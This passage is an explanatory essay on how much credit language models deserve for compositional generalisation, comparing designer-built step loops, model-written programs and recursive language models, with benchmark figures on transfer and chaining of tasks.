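With voting alone, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 14 checkers of each colour, none with 15 and nearly all with 16. Increasing size would not by itself produce this pattern, but a single step that the model consistently gets wrong is enough to make it fail a puzzle.

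### Did the model do the composing?

In the million-step run, people decided what counted as a step, wrote the rule for choosing it and wrote the loop that passed each position to the next call. Each call handled only one move, so the system generalised from single moves to a million while the network only had to be reliable at one. Calling this compositional generalisation by a language model credits the network with work its designers did. The same objection applies to Mamba's 1,000-digit sums, where the training data supplied the procedure, and to the addition experiment of 2022.

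The last-letter program is different because ChatGPT wrote the loop itself after a one-sentence request. A loop that works for any list expresses the general rule more clearly than a worked solution for twelve words. We would say that a person who writes a correct program for adding thousand-digit numbers understands addition, even though the computer does the carrying. The usual objection is that the model may have memorised such a common program. The Tower of Hanoi program in the dispute over Apple's puzzles had the same weakness.

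The RLM falls between these cases. The model wrote the program that split the questions into batches, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for the result without showing it a solution. But it was instructed to act "as an orchestrator, not a solver", with a suggested batch size of about 20 requests. When Zhang and colleagues removed this advice, results were similar on five of the six tasks, but on MRCRv2 the model learned a method that failed on longer texts. The shorter instructions still described the function for calling other models and what to use it for. In a small experiment in the million-step paper, GPT-4.1 mini also proposed its own ways of splitting multiplications. With voting on both the splits and the answers, it multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly every time and two six-digit numbers correctly about 95 per cent of the time.

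Testing on a new kind of task helps show how much credit the model deserves. For the million-step system, someone would have to write a new rule. The RLM can write a new program itself, but the skill it learned from short tasks transferred weakly. On eight long benchmarks that needed other methods, training raised Qwen3-30B's average score inside the RLM from 15.3 to 22.3 out of 100, no better than the 22.6 it got on its own. A stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, started at 46.1 inside the RLM, against 30.5 on its own, and the same training added only 2.4 points. It reached 58.5 after Claude Opus 5.5 had proposed a suitable program for each benchmark and built practice tasks around it, so much of that improvement came from another model's decomposition.

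Zhang and colleagues then tested whether this trained model could combine the methods it had learned. They chose 87 tasks that it solved 97.5 per cent of the time and joined them in random groups of four, where solving one task revealed the next. At the same reliability per task, the model would finish about 90 per cent of the groups. It finished 55.2 per cent, because it tried to do all four tasks in one growing conversation. A hint to solve one task and hand the rest to a fresh copy of itself lowered the score to 47.2 per cent. After training on examples of this approach, the model finished 77.5 per cent.
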